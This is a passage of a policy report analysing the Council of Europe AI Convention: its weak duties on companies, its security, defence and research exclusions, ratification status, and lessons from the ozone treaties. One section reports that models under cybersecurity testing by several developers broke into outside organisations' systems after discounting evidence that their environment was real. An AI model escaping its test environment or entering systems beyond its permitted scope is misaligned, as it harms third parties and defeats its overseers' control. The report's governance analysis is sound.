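| Reliability | Promote it, "as appropriate" |
| Safe innovation | Enable supervised testing environments, "as appropriate" |

The wording is weakest at the end of the list, where parties only have to promote reliability, the principle closest to the safety of frontier models. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, reliability should cover robustness, accuracy and security, and developers should treat safety as a core requirement throughout a system's life. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, and it relies heavily on technical standards and certification schemes.

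The treaty then deals with people harmed by AI systems. If an official refuses someone a welfare benefit on a model's advice, for example, the government must ensure that relevant information about the system is documented, that the applicant can get enough of it to contest the decision, and that an authority will hear a complaint. These duties apply only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and each party decides which ones do. Parties must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The Council of Europe adds that human oversight of decisions like the benefit refusal should, where appropriate, include limits that the system cannot override. This comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it concerns decisions about individuals.

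Article 16 is the most useful provision for frontier AI. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply throughout a system's life, include monitoring and documentation, and require testing before first release "where appropriate". According to the Council of Europe, such testing may involve giving independent auditors access to the system, and assessments should consider whether harm would be reversible. A model that could help somebody shut down a hospital's computers threatens human rights, so a government could cite Article 16 as a reason to make safety tests compulsory. But a reluctant government could instead sort systems into risk categories by use and require detailed assessments only for some categories.

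Article 16 also requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party decides whether a milder measure would be enough, so a government could consider a ban, reject it and still comply. The provision concerns uses, so it does not require parties to consider limiting the training of larger models.

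### Reports, supervisors and the Conference of the Parties

Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done, first within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. The Conference decides the format of the reports. A detailed report could show that a government had done nothing about companies, but the treaty does not require anyone to publish it.

The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help to settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding, and the text gives it no power to rule that a party has broken the treaty. Convention 108+ would go further by letting its committee evaluate each party and recommend corrections. The AI Convention's parties must agree on the Conference's procedures by consensus within a year of entry into force, so a single early member could block a strict reporting system. The Conference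 can also restrict the participation of a party that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations, which looks like a response to Russia's expulsion.

Each party must have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and has the powers and resources it needs. The Council of Europe describes this as "functional" independence and accepts that the body may sit within a government department. Mexico's transfer of data protection oversight to a ministry appears to breach the 2001 protocol to Convention 108, but a similar arrangement for AI might meet the AI convention's requirement.

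In Europe, the Court in Strasbourg may again provide some of the missing enforcement. Hoxtell suggests that it could use the AI convention to interpret existing human rights law, as it has done with Convention 108. This would help people an AI system has already harmed more than those worried about a model a company is still testing.

### Who decides whether companies are covered

The sharpest dispute in the negotiations was over whether the treaty should cover private companies by default. Hoxtell, who interviewed seven people in 2025, including negotiators, describes two competing designs. Under an opt-out, the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them. Under an opt-in, it would cover only public bodies and their contractors unless a government chose to add other companies.

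The American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on the public use of AI. Congress was still debating whether to regulate companies, and President Biden could act only through existing powers such as executive orders, which mostly applied to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the United States. The European Commission wanted the opt-out, arguing that companies can endanger people's rights just as public bodies can and that the treaty should match the AI Act, which covers both. Civil society groups also opposed the American position, arguing that most of the risks came from the way companies design and use AI.

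The EU had less to lose than this suggests, because its own companies would have to comply with the AI Act whatever the treaty required. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments considered wide membership more important than an ambitious text. Companies do not seem to have been worried either. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 working draft. Hoxtell explains that American companies expected no new rules from the treaty, and European companies already expected the AI Act.

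The compromise is in Article 3. The treaty's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, the party must declare how it will do this, and it can amend the declaration at any time. It can apply the treaty's principles and duties to these companies or take "other appropriate measures".

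Hoxtell regards this as a victory for the opt-in. That is right in substance, though no party may ignore companies altogether. According to the Council of Europe, a government that merely acknowledged the risks would not comply. But it would not necessarily need a new law, because administrative and voluntary measures can also be enough. A government could therefore argue that it had met its duty by encouraging frontier developers to publish safety policies, which several already do.

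Switzerland is one example of how a government might combine these options. It has no general AI law, and in February 2025 its government decided to ratify the treaty and change Swiss law where necessary. Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the federal communications office, describes a planned bill with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments will cover the rest. The office has already published a guide to help companies write their own codes of conduct. In February 2026 an advisory board chaired by a federal minister discussed such codes as a way to implement the treaty, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

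The Swiss bill is the best evidence so far that the treaty can change national law. The government is writing binding rules that it might otherwise have left for later, although pressure from the neighbouring EU's AI Act probably also matters. It aims to legislate sector by sector where possible, with general rules only in key areas such as data protection. The plans do not single out the developers of the most capable models. Public consultation will not begin until spring 2027, so ratification that year looks unlikely.

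### Three declarations and an existing law

By October 2026, only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had made a declaration about companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles and duties to private companies in full. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations.

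The EU declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them, a list that does not include training.

The AI Act itself seriously constrains frontier developers. Companies whose models may pose systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine offenders up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

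The treaty caused none of this. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, the same month negotiators finished the treaty text. Hoxtell reports that the Commission deliberately slowed the treaty talks until it had a mandate, which it received while the EU was still writing the Act. The Act therefore shaped the treaty.

The treaty might discourage the EU from repealing the Act completely, since the EU would then need some other way to meet its obligations. But the EU could drop all its rules on general-purpose models and still comply with the treaty, which contains no such rules. The EU could also change its declaration.

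### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the EU. To take effect, the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state. Even if all four had come the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027, because at least three months must pass after the fifth ratification.

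The EU took 20 months to ratify after signing, even though it already had a law to implement the treaty. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). The EU completed ratification on 15 May at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

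The three missing ratifications must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. The 27 EU countries will not ratify individually, because the Council of the European Union, where their governments meet, holds that the EU has exclusive power to conclude the treaty and that "only the Union should become a party". Fifteen of the 19 have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

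Ten of the fifteen have close ties to the EU. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part in its single market, and Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine are candidates for EU membership. Most of these countries can expect to adopt the AI Act or something like it, so ratifying the treaty would require little more of them. The other five are Andorra, Armenia, San Marino, Switzerland and Britain. Hoxtell thinks the treaty will probably get its five ratifications, which seems right. A wait of two years is not unusual, and Convention 108 took more than four. But if the first parties are mostly countries that follow EU law anyway, the treaty will add little to what their companies must do.

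Five of the eleven countries outside Europe that helped negotiate the treaty have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Neither China nor any African country took part in the negotiations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council of Europe's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

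These countries also have less reason to join than Britain had to join Convention 108 in the 1980s, because joining the AI Convention does not give a country's companies comparable access to foreign customers, data or chips.

### The United States and Britain

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. Hoxtell considers it "highly unlikely" that the Trump administration will ratify, and President Trump has revoked the executive order on AI that shaped the American negotiating position. A treaty of this kind normally needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, and the president must then complete the ratification, so a more supportive Congress would not be enough.

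American ratification might also achieve less than it appears to. The government could choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, and it could use a clause that lets federal countries limit what they promise on behalf of their regions. Washington would then have to inform states such as California of the treaty's provisions and recommend them, but could not be held responsible if the states did nothing.

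Britain also signed on the first day, but by October 2026 it had neither ratified nor made a declaration about companies. A government that decided to ratify could probably do so within months. It can usually ratify a treaty after laying it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, provided that neither House objects, and it could rely heavily on existing equality, data protection and human rights law to meet this treaty's requirements. However, Britain supported the American position on companies, so it might well choose the looser option for them.

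### What four developers owe

Suppose four companies, in San Francisco, Beijing, London and Paris, are each about to release a model, and their own tests show it can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids. The treaty does not currently require any of them to repeat the tests, warn a government or delay the release. The table shows each company's current position under the treaty and what would change if the treaty were in force and the company's government were a party to it.

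| Developer in | Government's position, October 2026 | What the treaty could add |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Signed, not ratified | Rules for work done on behalf of the government; anything else depends on the declaration |
| Beijing | Not a signatory | As in San Francisco, but China would first need an invitation from the existing parties |
| London | Signed, not ratified | As in San Francisco; voluntary testing might be enough |
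| Paris | The EU has ratified | Nothing beyond the AI Act |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. If the United States ratified the treaty, it would cover any system that either company ran on behalf of a federal agency, unless the work concerned national security or defence. The companies would more likely have to consider SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, when the treaty was not in force. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Schwab and colleagues describe its two main triggers as "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents".

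The existing parties seem very unlikely to agree unanimously to invite China to join a treaty about human rights and democracy. But a Chinese developer would still have to comply with the AI Act if it offered a model in the EU.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. After ratifying the convention, the British government could, without requiring anything new of DeepMind, declare that the tests its AI Security Institute carries out with developers' cooperation address the risk.

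**Paris.** Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, trains general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that it falls below the computing threshold in the Californian law. If its new model crossed the EU's lower threshold, the AI Act would require Mistral to assess and reduce the danger to power grids. The Act would impose the same duties without the treaty, and would also impose them on the other three companies if they sold their models in France.

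The Paris example raises the question of whether EU law might also change how companies behave elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues review two arguments. The first is that the EU's influence will be weaker than it was for data protection, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for European customers. The second is that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models may use it as their global standard, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and a separate version for Europe would be expensive. The second argument seems stronger for the most dangerous abilities, because a developer that removes one from a model for Europe has little reason to pay for a second version that keeps it. But this influence would come from the size of the European market, and the treaty adds nothing to it.

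### What governments choose when the choice is theirs

Because the treaty leaves so much to national law, its effect on frontier developers depends on what governments choose to do. Schwab and colleagues checked 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited practices and incident reporting as of July 2026.

Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost four times as many prohibitions concerned uses of AI as concerned a system's capabilities. Most governments had given the work to existing regulators, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on the results.

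The survey does not measure the treaty's influence, and it leaves out the United States and China, where the most capable models come from. But it suggests that many governments will probably use the freedom the treaty gives them to rely on strategies, guidance and rules for those who use AI, all of which can count as measures under the treaty. A government that evaluates models but cannot stop an unsafe release might still comply.

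### The treaty's pace and the pace of AI

The Council of Europe set up its first committee to study an AI treaty in September 2019. The treaty opened for signature five years later, and by early December 2026 it had been open for 27 months. For comparison, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a March 2025 paper by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated that the best model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about an hour. It found that the length of task models could complete at that rate had been doubling about every seven months.

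Since March 2025 the treaty has gone from 15 signatures to 21 and gained its only ratification. Even at the pace METR measured then, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow by about a third in the three months between the fifth ratification and entry into force, and about elevenfold in the two years a new party has to submit its first report. Progress may slow, and a model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. Even so, a government's first report could easily describe measures designed for models that companies no longer sell.

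The slow pace matters less for the treaty's principles. A duty to test systems before release, where appropriate, applies to a 2029 model as well as a 2024 one, and the drafters deliberately avoided tying the text to particular technologies. The problem is that the treaty leaves out the details that would need regular updates, such as which models to test and for what. National regulators can update these quickly if their governments have given them the power to do so, but the treaty does not require governments to give them this power over frontier models.

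### Would a stricter treaty have done better?

Defenders of the AI Convention argue that a treaty must first attract members. A text that covered all companies by default might have lost the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Countries with little experience of AI regulation can join without copying the whole AI Act, and the Conference of the Parties will give them a place to learn from others. According to Hoxtell, Chile, Brazil, South Korea and Ghana are among the states that have shown interest in becoming observers. The preamble also anticipates further instruments on specific issues, and the Council of Europe intended to make major changes through protocols. Defenders can point to the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which also started with general rules and has since attracted members around the world.

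The treaty can also fairly be judged by its own aims, which are to protect people from discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions. The Swiss bill suggests that it can help with these. Nobody can show that a stricter text would have won more support.

The defence is weaker for frontier AI. The negotiators let governments choose how to treat companies, largely to attract the United States, which has signed but will probably not ratify. Britain, Canada and Japan, which wanted the same concession, have not ratified either. The treaty therefore has looser rules for companies and still does not bind the countries where most frontier developers work. The cybercrime convention also offers governments practical help from other countries in obtaining electronic evidence, while the AI Convention mostly offers consultation and advice.

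A protocol on frontier models would face the same difficulty, because it would bind only the states that joined it. Its first members would probably be the EU and countries close to it, and their main influence over developers in San Francisco or Beijing would be control over access to their markets. The EU can already set conditions for that access through the AI Act and can change them without a protocol.

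## What the AI Convention leaves out: security, defence and unreleased systems

The AI Convention's exclusions for national security, defence and unreleased systems leave out much of what frontier developers do, because these companies train and test models long before release and sell some of them to armed forces. The exclusions are among the treaty's main weaknesses on the second question, whether the text covers the activity. The exclusion for unreleased systems became a practical problem in 2026, when models that several companies were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations.

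### The wording of Article 3

Article 3(2) lets a party choose whether to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The party does not have to announce what it has left out, whereas Convention 108 made states file a public declaration. A party's reports to the Conference of the Parties need only cover what it has done to apply the treaty.

Article 3(2) adds an "understanding" that security work will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. It is unclear whether a government that broke human rights law would lose the exclusion or would only be in breach of that law. The second reading seems more likely, because the treaty gives nobody the power to withdraw the exclusion.

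According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the exclusion applies whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor does the work, but only as far as the work relates to national security. If an intelligence agency and a hospital use the same "dual-use" system, meaning one with both security and civilian purposes, the treaty still covers the hospital's use. It also covers ordinary police work, including work on threats to public security, unless national security is at stake.

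National security is hard to distinguish from public security, as Verfassungsblog notes in discussing a similar exclusion in the EU's AI Act. A police force's use of a model to search for terrorists could count as either, and the force's own government would decide which.

Article 3(4) puts all matters relating to defence outside the treaty, with no reference to human rights. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin, lawyers from the International Commission of Jurists, argue that the statute is a poor justification for the exclusion. They say it keeps the organisation out of subjects such as military spending and alliances, but not out of human rights in wartime. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, has an article on which rights states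 may suspend in a war.

The research exclusion in Article 3(3) is narrower. It covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even for excluded research, the treaty encourages governments to set up supervised testing environments and requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant effects of AI on people's rights, including risks that arise in research. According to the Council of Europe, a system must in principle comply with the treaty once it becomes available, including in how it was designed and developed, so the exclusion postpones some duties.

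### How security came to be left out

Hoxtell gives two reasons why American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover national security. First, the treaty would be open to governments worldwide, and rules on security work would keep out countries, such as China, that would not accept them. Second, the negotiators thought that states that respect human rights should not use security as an excuse for exceptions.

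The European Commission could not agree to cover national security, because EU governments had given it no mandate to do so in the Strasbourg talks. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act had excluded military purposes but did not mention national security. EU governments had that exclusion widened, insisting that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. Babická and Giacomin write that the Commission itself lobbied for an explicit exclusion in the convention to match the Act. The United States had wanted the convention to cover intelligence agencies but not companies, while the Commission had wanted the reverse. The United States eventually accepted the exclusion, and the final text is weak on both.

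The EU has also limited what it will do about the exclusion. The Conference of the Parties can recommend how to interpret the treaty, including where national security ends. However, the 2025 proposal for the EU to join, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265*, tells the Commission to "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on security work there. The same document says that the EU will seek 27 votes, one for each member state. If it gets them, the largest bloc in the Conference will take no position on the exclusion.

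Research was less contentious. Civil society groups wanted duties at every stage of an AI system's life, and some called for compulsory human rights assessments at the design stage. They warned that companies could otherwise develop harmful systems without scrutiny. Governments feared that detailed rules would stifle innovation and preferred to concentrate on use, where they thought the risks arose. Babická and Giacomin note that an earlier draft of the convention explicitly covered design and development. They also criticise the final text for not explaining how to tell which tests could be harmful.

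The AI Act has similar exclusions, but with important differences in wording. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 2* gives the security rule, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes the research rules.

| | AI Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Parties may leave out work "related to" it | Does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively" for it |
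| Defence | Outside the treaty | Same rule as for national security |
| Research and testing | Outside until the system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights | Outside until the developer markets the system or puts it into service, except for testing in real-world conditions |
| Systems made only for scientific research | No separate rule | Outside the Act |

The EU AI Act's exemption is narrower than the Convention's because it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells one model to banks and to an intelligence agency cannot use the agency's contract to exempt the banks' version from the Act. The Convention's explanatory report supports much the same result, but it is only guidance.

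### Does human rights law fill the gap?

Civil society groups feared that the security exclusion would shield almost any abuse. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called the treaty's provisions "overbroad and fraught with caveats" in SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*. The article adds that governments can present almost anything as a security matter when international tensions are high.

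Defenders of the exclusion reply that security agencies must still obey human rights law. The explanatory report lists the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN covenant on civil and political rights among the treaties that continue to apply. According to the report, security work that interferes with rights must have a basis in law and, where those treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate.

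That is true, and it matters a good deal in Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights has enforced these conditions against intelligence agencies. It matters less elsewhere. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, a position paper from CINGO, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, notes that the European Convention does not bind countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan. They have other human rights obligations, but no comparable court. The United States is a party to the UN covenant but does not let individuals complain to the covenant's committee.

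The reply also leaves out what the AI Convention would have added. According to its explanatory report, the treaty creates no new human rights. It adds procedures, such as risk assessment and independent oversight. Human rights law protects a person whose messages an agency reads unlawfully, but it does not clearly require the agency to test a model before relying on it. Existing human rights law therefore still applies to the excluded activities, but most of what the treaty added does not.

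### Training runs and internal use

If a company starts training its next model, Article 3(3) almost certainly puts the run outside the treaty, because nobody can use the model yet and training is not testing. Governments should still share what they know about research risks, but the treaty does not require the company to tell its government anything. If the company later releases the model, its government could ask how the company developed it, but by then the model would already have any dangerous abilities.

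The European Commission takes a broader view of the AI Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission told Tech Policy Press that developers must assess and reduce an advanced model's systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*. A developer may therefore have to account for a training run after it sells the model in the EU, but may never come under this duty if it keeps the model to itself.

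Internal use is less clear, for example if the company lets its engineers use the finished model to write code and plan experiments but does not offer it to customers. The treaty does not define "made available for use". The explanatory report lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as a stage before deployment, which suggests giving the system to somebody, but it does not specify whether the company's own staff count. If they do, the research exclusion ends when they get access. If they do not, the company could use the model for years, even to build its successor, without the treaty applying.

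The EU's AI Act covers internal use better. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, the Act draws no line between internal and external systems. It covers a general-purpose model once the company builds the model into a system and puts that system into service, even if only internally. The exemption for systems made only for scientific research is narrow, and a coding assistant that also works on commercial products would probably not qualify. However, the Act applies only if the system or its output is used in the EU, so a Californian company can easily stay outside it.

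### The models that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported similar cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it examined four in which its Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing credentials. According to Soares, the model believed the systems were within the scope of the test.

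Article 3(3) handles these cases better than the others. A cybersecurity test with a live internet connection can clearly interfere with people's rights, for example by exposing personal data on the systems that the model enters. The treaty would therefore cover such tests, even if the connection was accidental, because the wording concerns how the company runs the test and not what it intended.

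Before the break-ins, Anthropic thought its tests were isolated, so it would probably have told any regulator who asked that the exclusion applied. A government could avoid this problem by treating every test of a model's hacking ability as potentially harmful, but the treaty does not require this. In any case, the treaty did not bind the companies' home government when the incidents happened.

### The dispute over the AI Act's research exemption

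The AI Act was in force, but whether it applied to the incidents is disputed. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026, soon after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one subject was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

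On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had asked for more. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the legal dispute that Euronews described. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the AI Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company had put into service an agent that had escaped. An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this ("We won't enforce in the testing phase") but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

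Scannell's argument fits the wording better. A break-in is not a sale, and it is hard to describe as the company's own use of the model for its intended purpose. The Act's rule on testing in real-world conditions does not help much either, because it refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a related point to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market.

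But the Commission could have a case even if it lost that argument. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU and have signed its code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. If any of the tests involved a model already on sale, the research exemption would not apply. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

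As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was "currently assessing the replies" from the two companies.

The AI Convention could affect this dispute once it is in force. EU courts interpret EU laws, as far as possible, in line with treaties that the EU has joined, and the EU has chosen to carry out this treaty through the AI Act and other existing laws. The Commission could argue that the treaty covers dangerous tests, so judges should read the Act's exemption narrowly. The treaty would then have a legal effect, but a modest one, because the EU's declaration about companies does not mention testing.

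The incidents also show how much a regulator depends on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained in July that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May. In October the Commission's scientific advisers raised the concern that companies may be leaving many incidents unreported.

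### Military targeting

In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, a targeting system supplied by Palantir. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision.

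Even if the United States were a party, Article 3(4) would put the targeting outside the treaty. Without that exclusion, Palantir and Anthropic would probably count as companies acting on a government's behalf, and the treaty would apply to the system in full. The government would have to document the system, assess its risks and give affected families a way to complain. With the exclusion, the targeting is mainly subject to the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians but has no specific rules on testing or documenting AI.

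The AI Act leaves the same gap. Its preamble, quoted on the website of the data protection firm DATUREX, states that a civilian system falls outside the Act when somebody uses it for military purposes, with or without changes. But military use of a model does not exempt its other uses from either text. A hospital's use of Claude, for example, would still fall under the AI Convention even if the Pentagon also used Claude.

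The boundary is less certain for work done before a system is used. A general-purpose model acquires military and civilian abilities in the same training run. A government that financed the run for its armed forces could call the whole project a defence matter, and companies that want to avoid supervision would have some reason to encourage this.

### Tests by a state institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a public body, so if Britain ratified, the treaty would apply in full to the institute's model tests unless an exclusion covered them.

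If the government treated a test of an unreleased model as research, it would still have to share significant risks with the other parties where appropriate, because Article 3(3) preserves that duty. It would not have to do so if it treated the same test as national security work, because Article 3(2) does not preserve the duty. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids are easy to describe as security work, and other governments need the results of those tests most. The research exclusion does not cover models already on the market, so the government could exclude tests of them only on national security grounds.

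There may be good reasons not to publish such results, since they could help an attacker. But a government can share a warning confidentially, and the treaty does not require publication.

### Conditions instead of an exclusion

The AI Convention could have covered security work and let governments depart from particular rules under stated conditions. CINGO proposed two ways to do this. The treaty could leave national security unmentioned, so that national courts would weigh it against people's rights under existing human rights law. Or it could mention security only as a ground for restrictions that are clear in law, necessary and proportionate. Article 9 of Convention 108 uses much the same test.

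European governments did not object in principle to conditions on intelligence work, since they had already accepted them when they joined Convention 108. The main difference is that each state joined Convention 108 itself, while the EU joins the AI Convention on behalf of all 27 member states and has no authority over their national security. Member states could solve this by joining alongside the EU and accepting the security provisions in their own names. The 2025 proposal allows them to join, but only if the EU fails to get its 27 votes.

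The strongest argument for the exclusion is that some states would otherwise have stayed out. This is hard to test, and it is weakened by the fact that the United States, which had the most powerful military in the negotiations, was willing to accept some rules. But the Americans partly wanted rules that would deter China from joining. That makes sense in a treaty among democracies but would defeat the purpose of one on frontier AI, which needs China as a party. Negotiators of such a treaty would have to find conditions that both the Chinese and the American security services could accept, and these would probably be fewer and more technical than those in human rights law.

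Convention 108 lets a security service keep its files secret but still requires it to keep them secure. An AI treaty could likewise let an agency keep its uses of a model secret while requiring it to protect the weights from theft, test the model in isolation from the internet, and have someone outside the agency check that it had done both.

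## What the ozone, tobacco and climate treaties achieved

Convention 108 attracted many members and led some of them to legislate, but it provided no remedy when a party broke it. The ozone, tobacco and climate treaties help show whether that record is typical. The ozone treaties ended almost all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Researchers disagree about whether the World Health Organization's tobacco convention reduced smoking, and global emissions have kept rising under the climate treaties. Convention 108 has more in common with the tobacco and climate treaties than with the ozone treaties, which are unusual.

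### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that screens out ultraviolet radiation. According to the OECD, the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, after failing to agree on limits for CFCs. Under the text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, parties are to take "appropriate measures" and cooperate on research and on drafting protocols. They must control an activity only if it turns out to harm the ozone layer. The convention sets no limit on any chemical, so a party could comply while its factories made more CFCs every year.

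Soon afterwards the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, two and a half years after Vienna, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. The original text, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, set specific limits. Each party had to hold its use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production.

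The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to enter into force, but those states had to account for at least two thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances. This kept the limits from taking effect before the main consumers had joined. The protocol still entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after it opened for signature. Convention 108+ requires only a certain number of states, so Monaco's ratification counts as much as Britain's.

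### Tightening the limits without new ratifications

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to change the limits on chemicals it already covers, which the protocol calls making an adjustment. They must try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, though under the 1987 text that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after they are notified. Proposals must circulate six months before the meeting, so a change takes at least a year.

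The parties used this power almost at once to change the limits on the main CFCs in richer countries. The Marine Mammal Commission reproduces part of the 1990 version, and the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gives the current dates.

| Version | First cut of at least half | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 text | July 1998 | No date |
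| After the 1990 adjustment | January 1995 | January 2000 |
| After the 1992 adjustment | January 1994 | January 1996 |

Within five years, the parties to the Montreal Protocol strengthened its target from halving CFC use to ending it. Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment that each state must ratify. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products, do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. The parties added them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which took effect in 2019, still much faster than the update to Convention 108.

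### Outsiders, poorer countries and late compliers

A country that stayed out of the protocol could in theory have kept making cheap CFCs while others paid to protect the ozone layer. Article 4 was meant to remove that advantage. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. They also had to list products containing CFCs and stop importing them from non-parties. The list, adopted in 1991, included refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. Parties had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties too.

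Article 4 also sensibly lets a non-party keep exporting to parties if a meeting of the parties finds that it respects the limits and it has supplied the data to prove it. The ban therefore targets countries that avoid the limits, and a government with political reasons for not joining can still escape it by complying.

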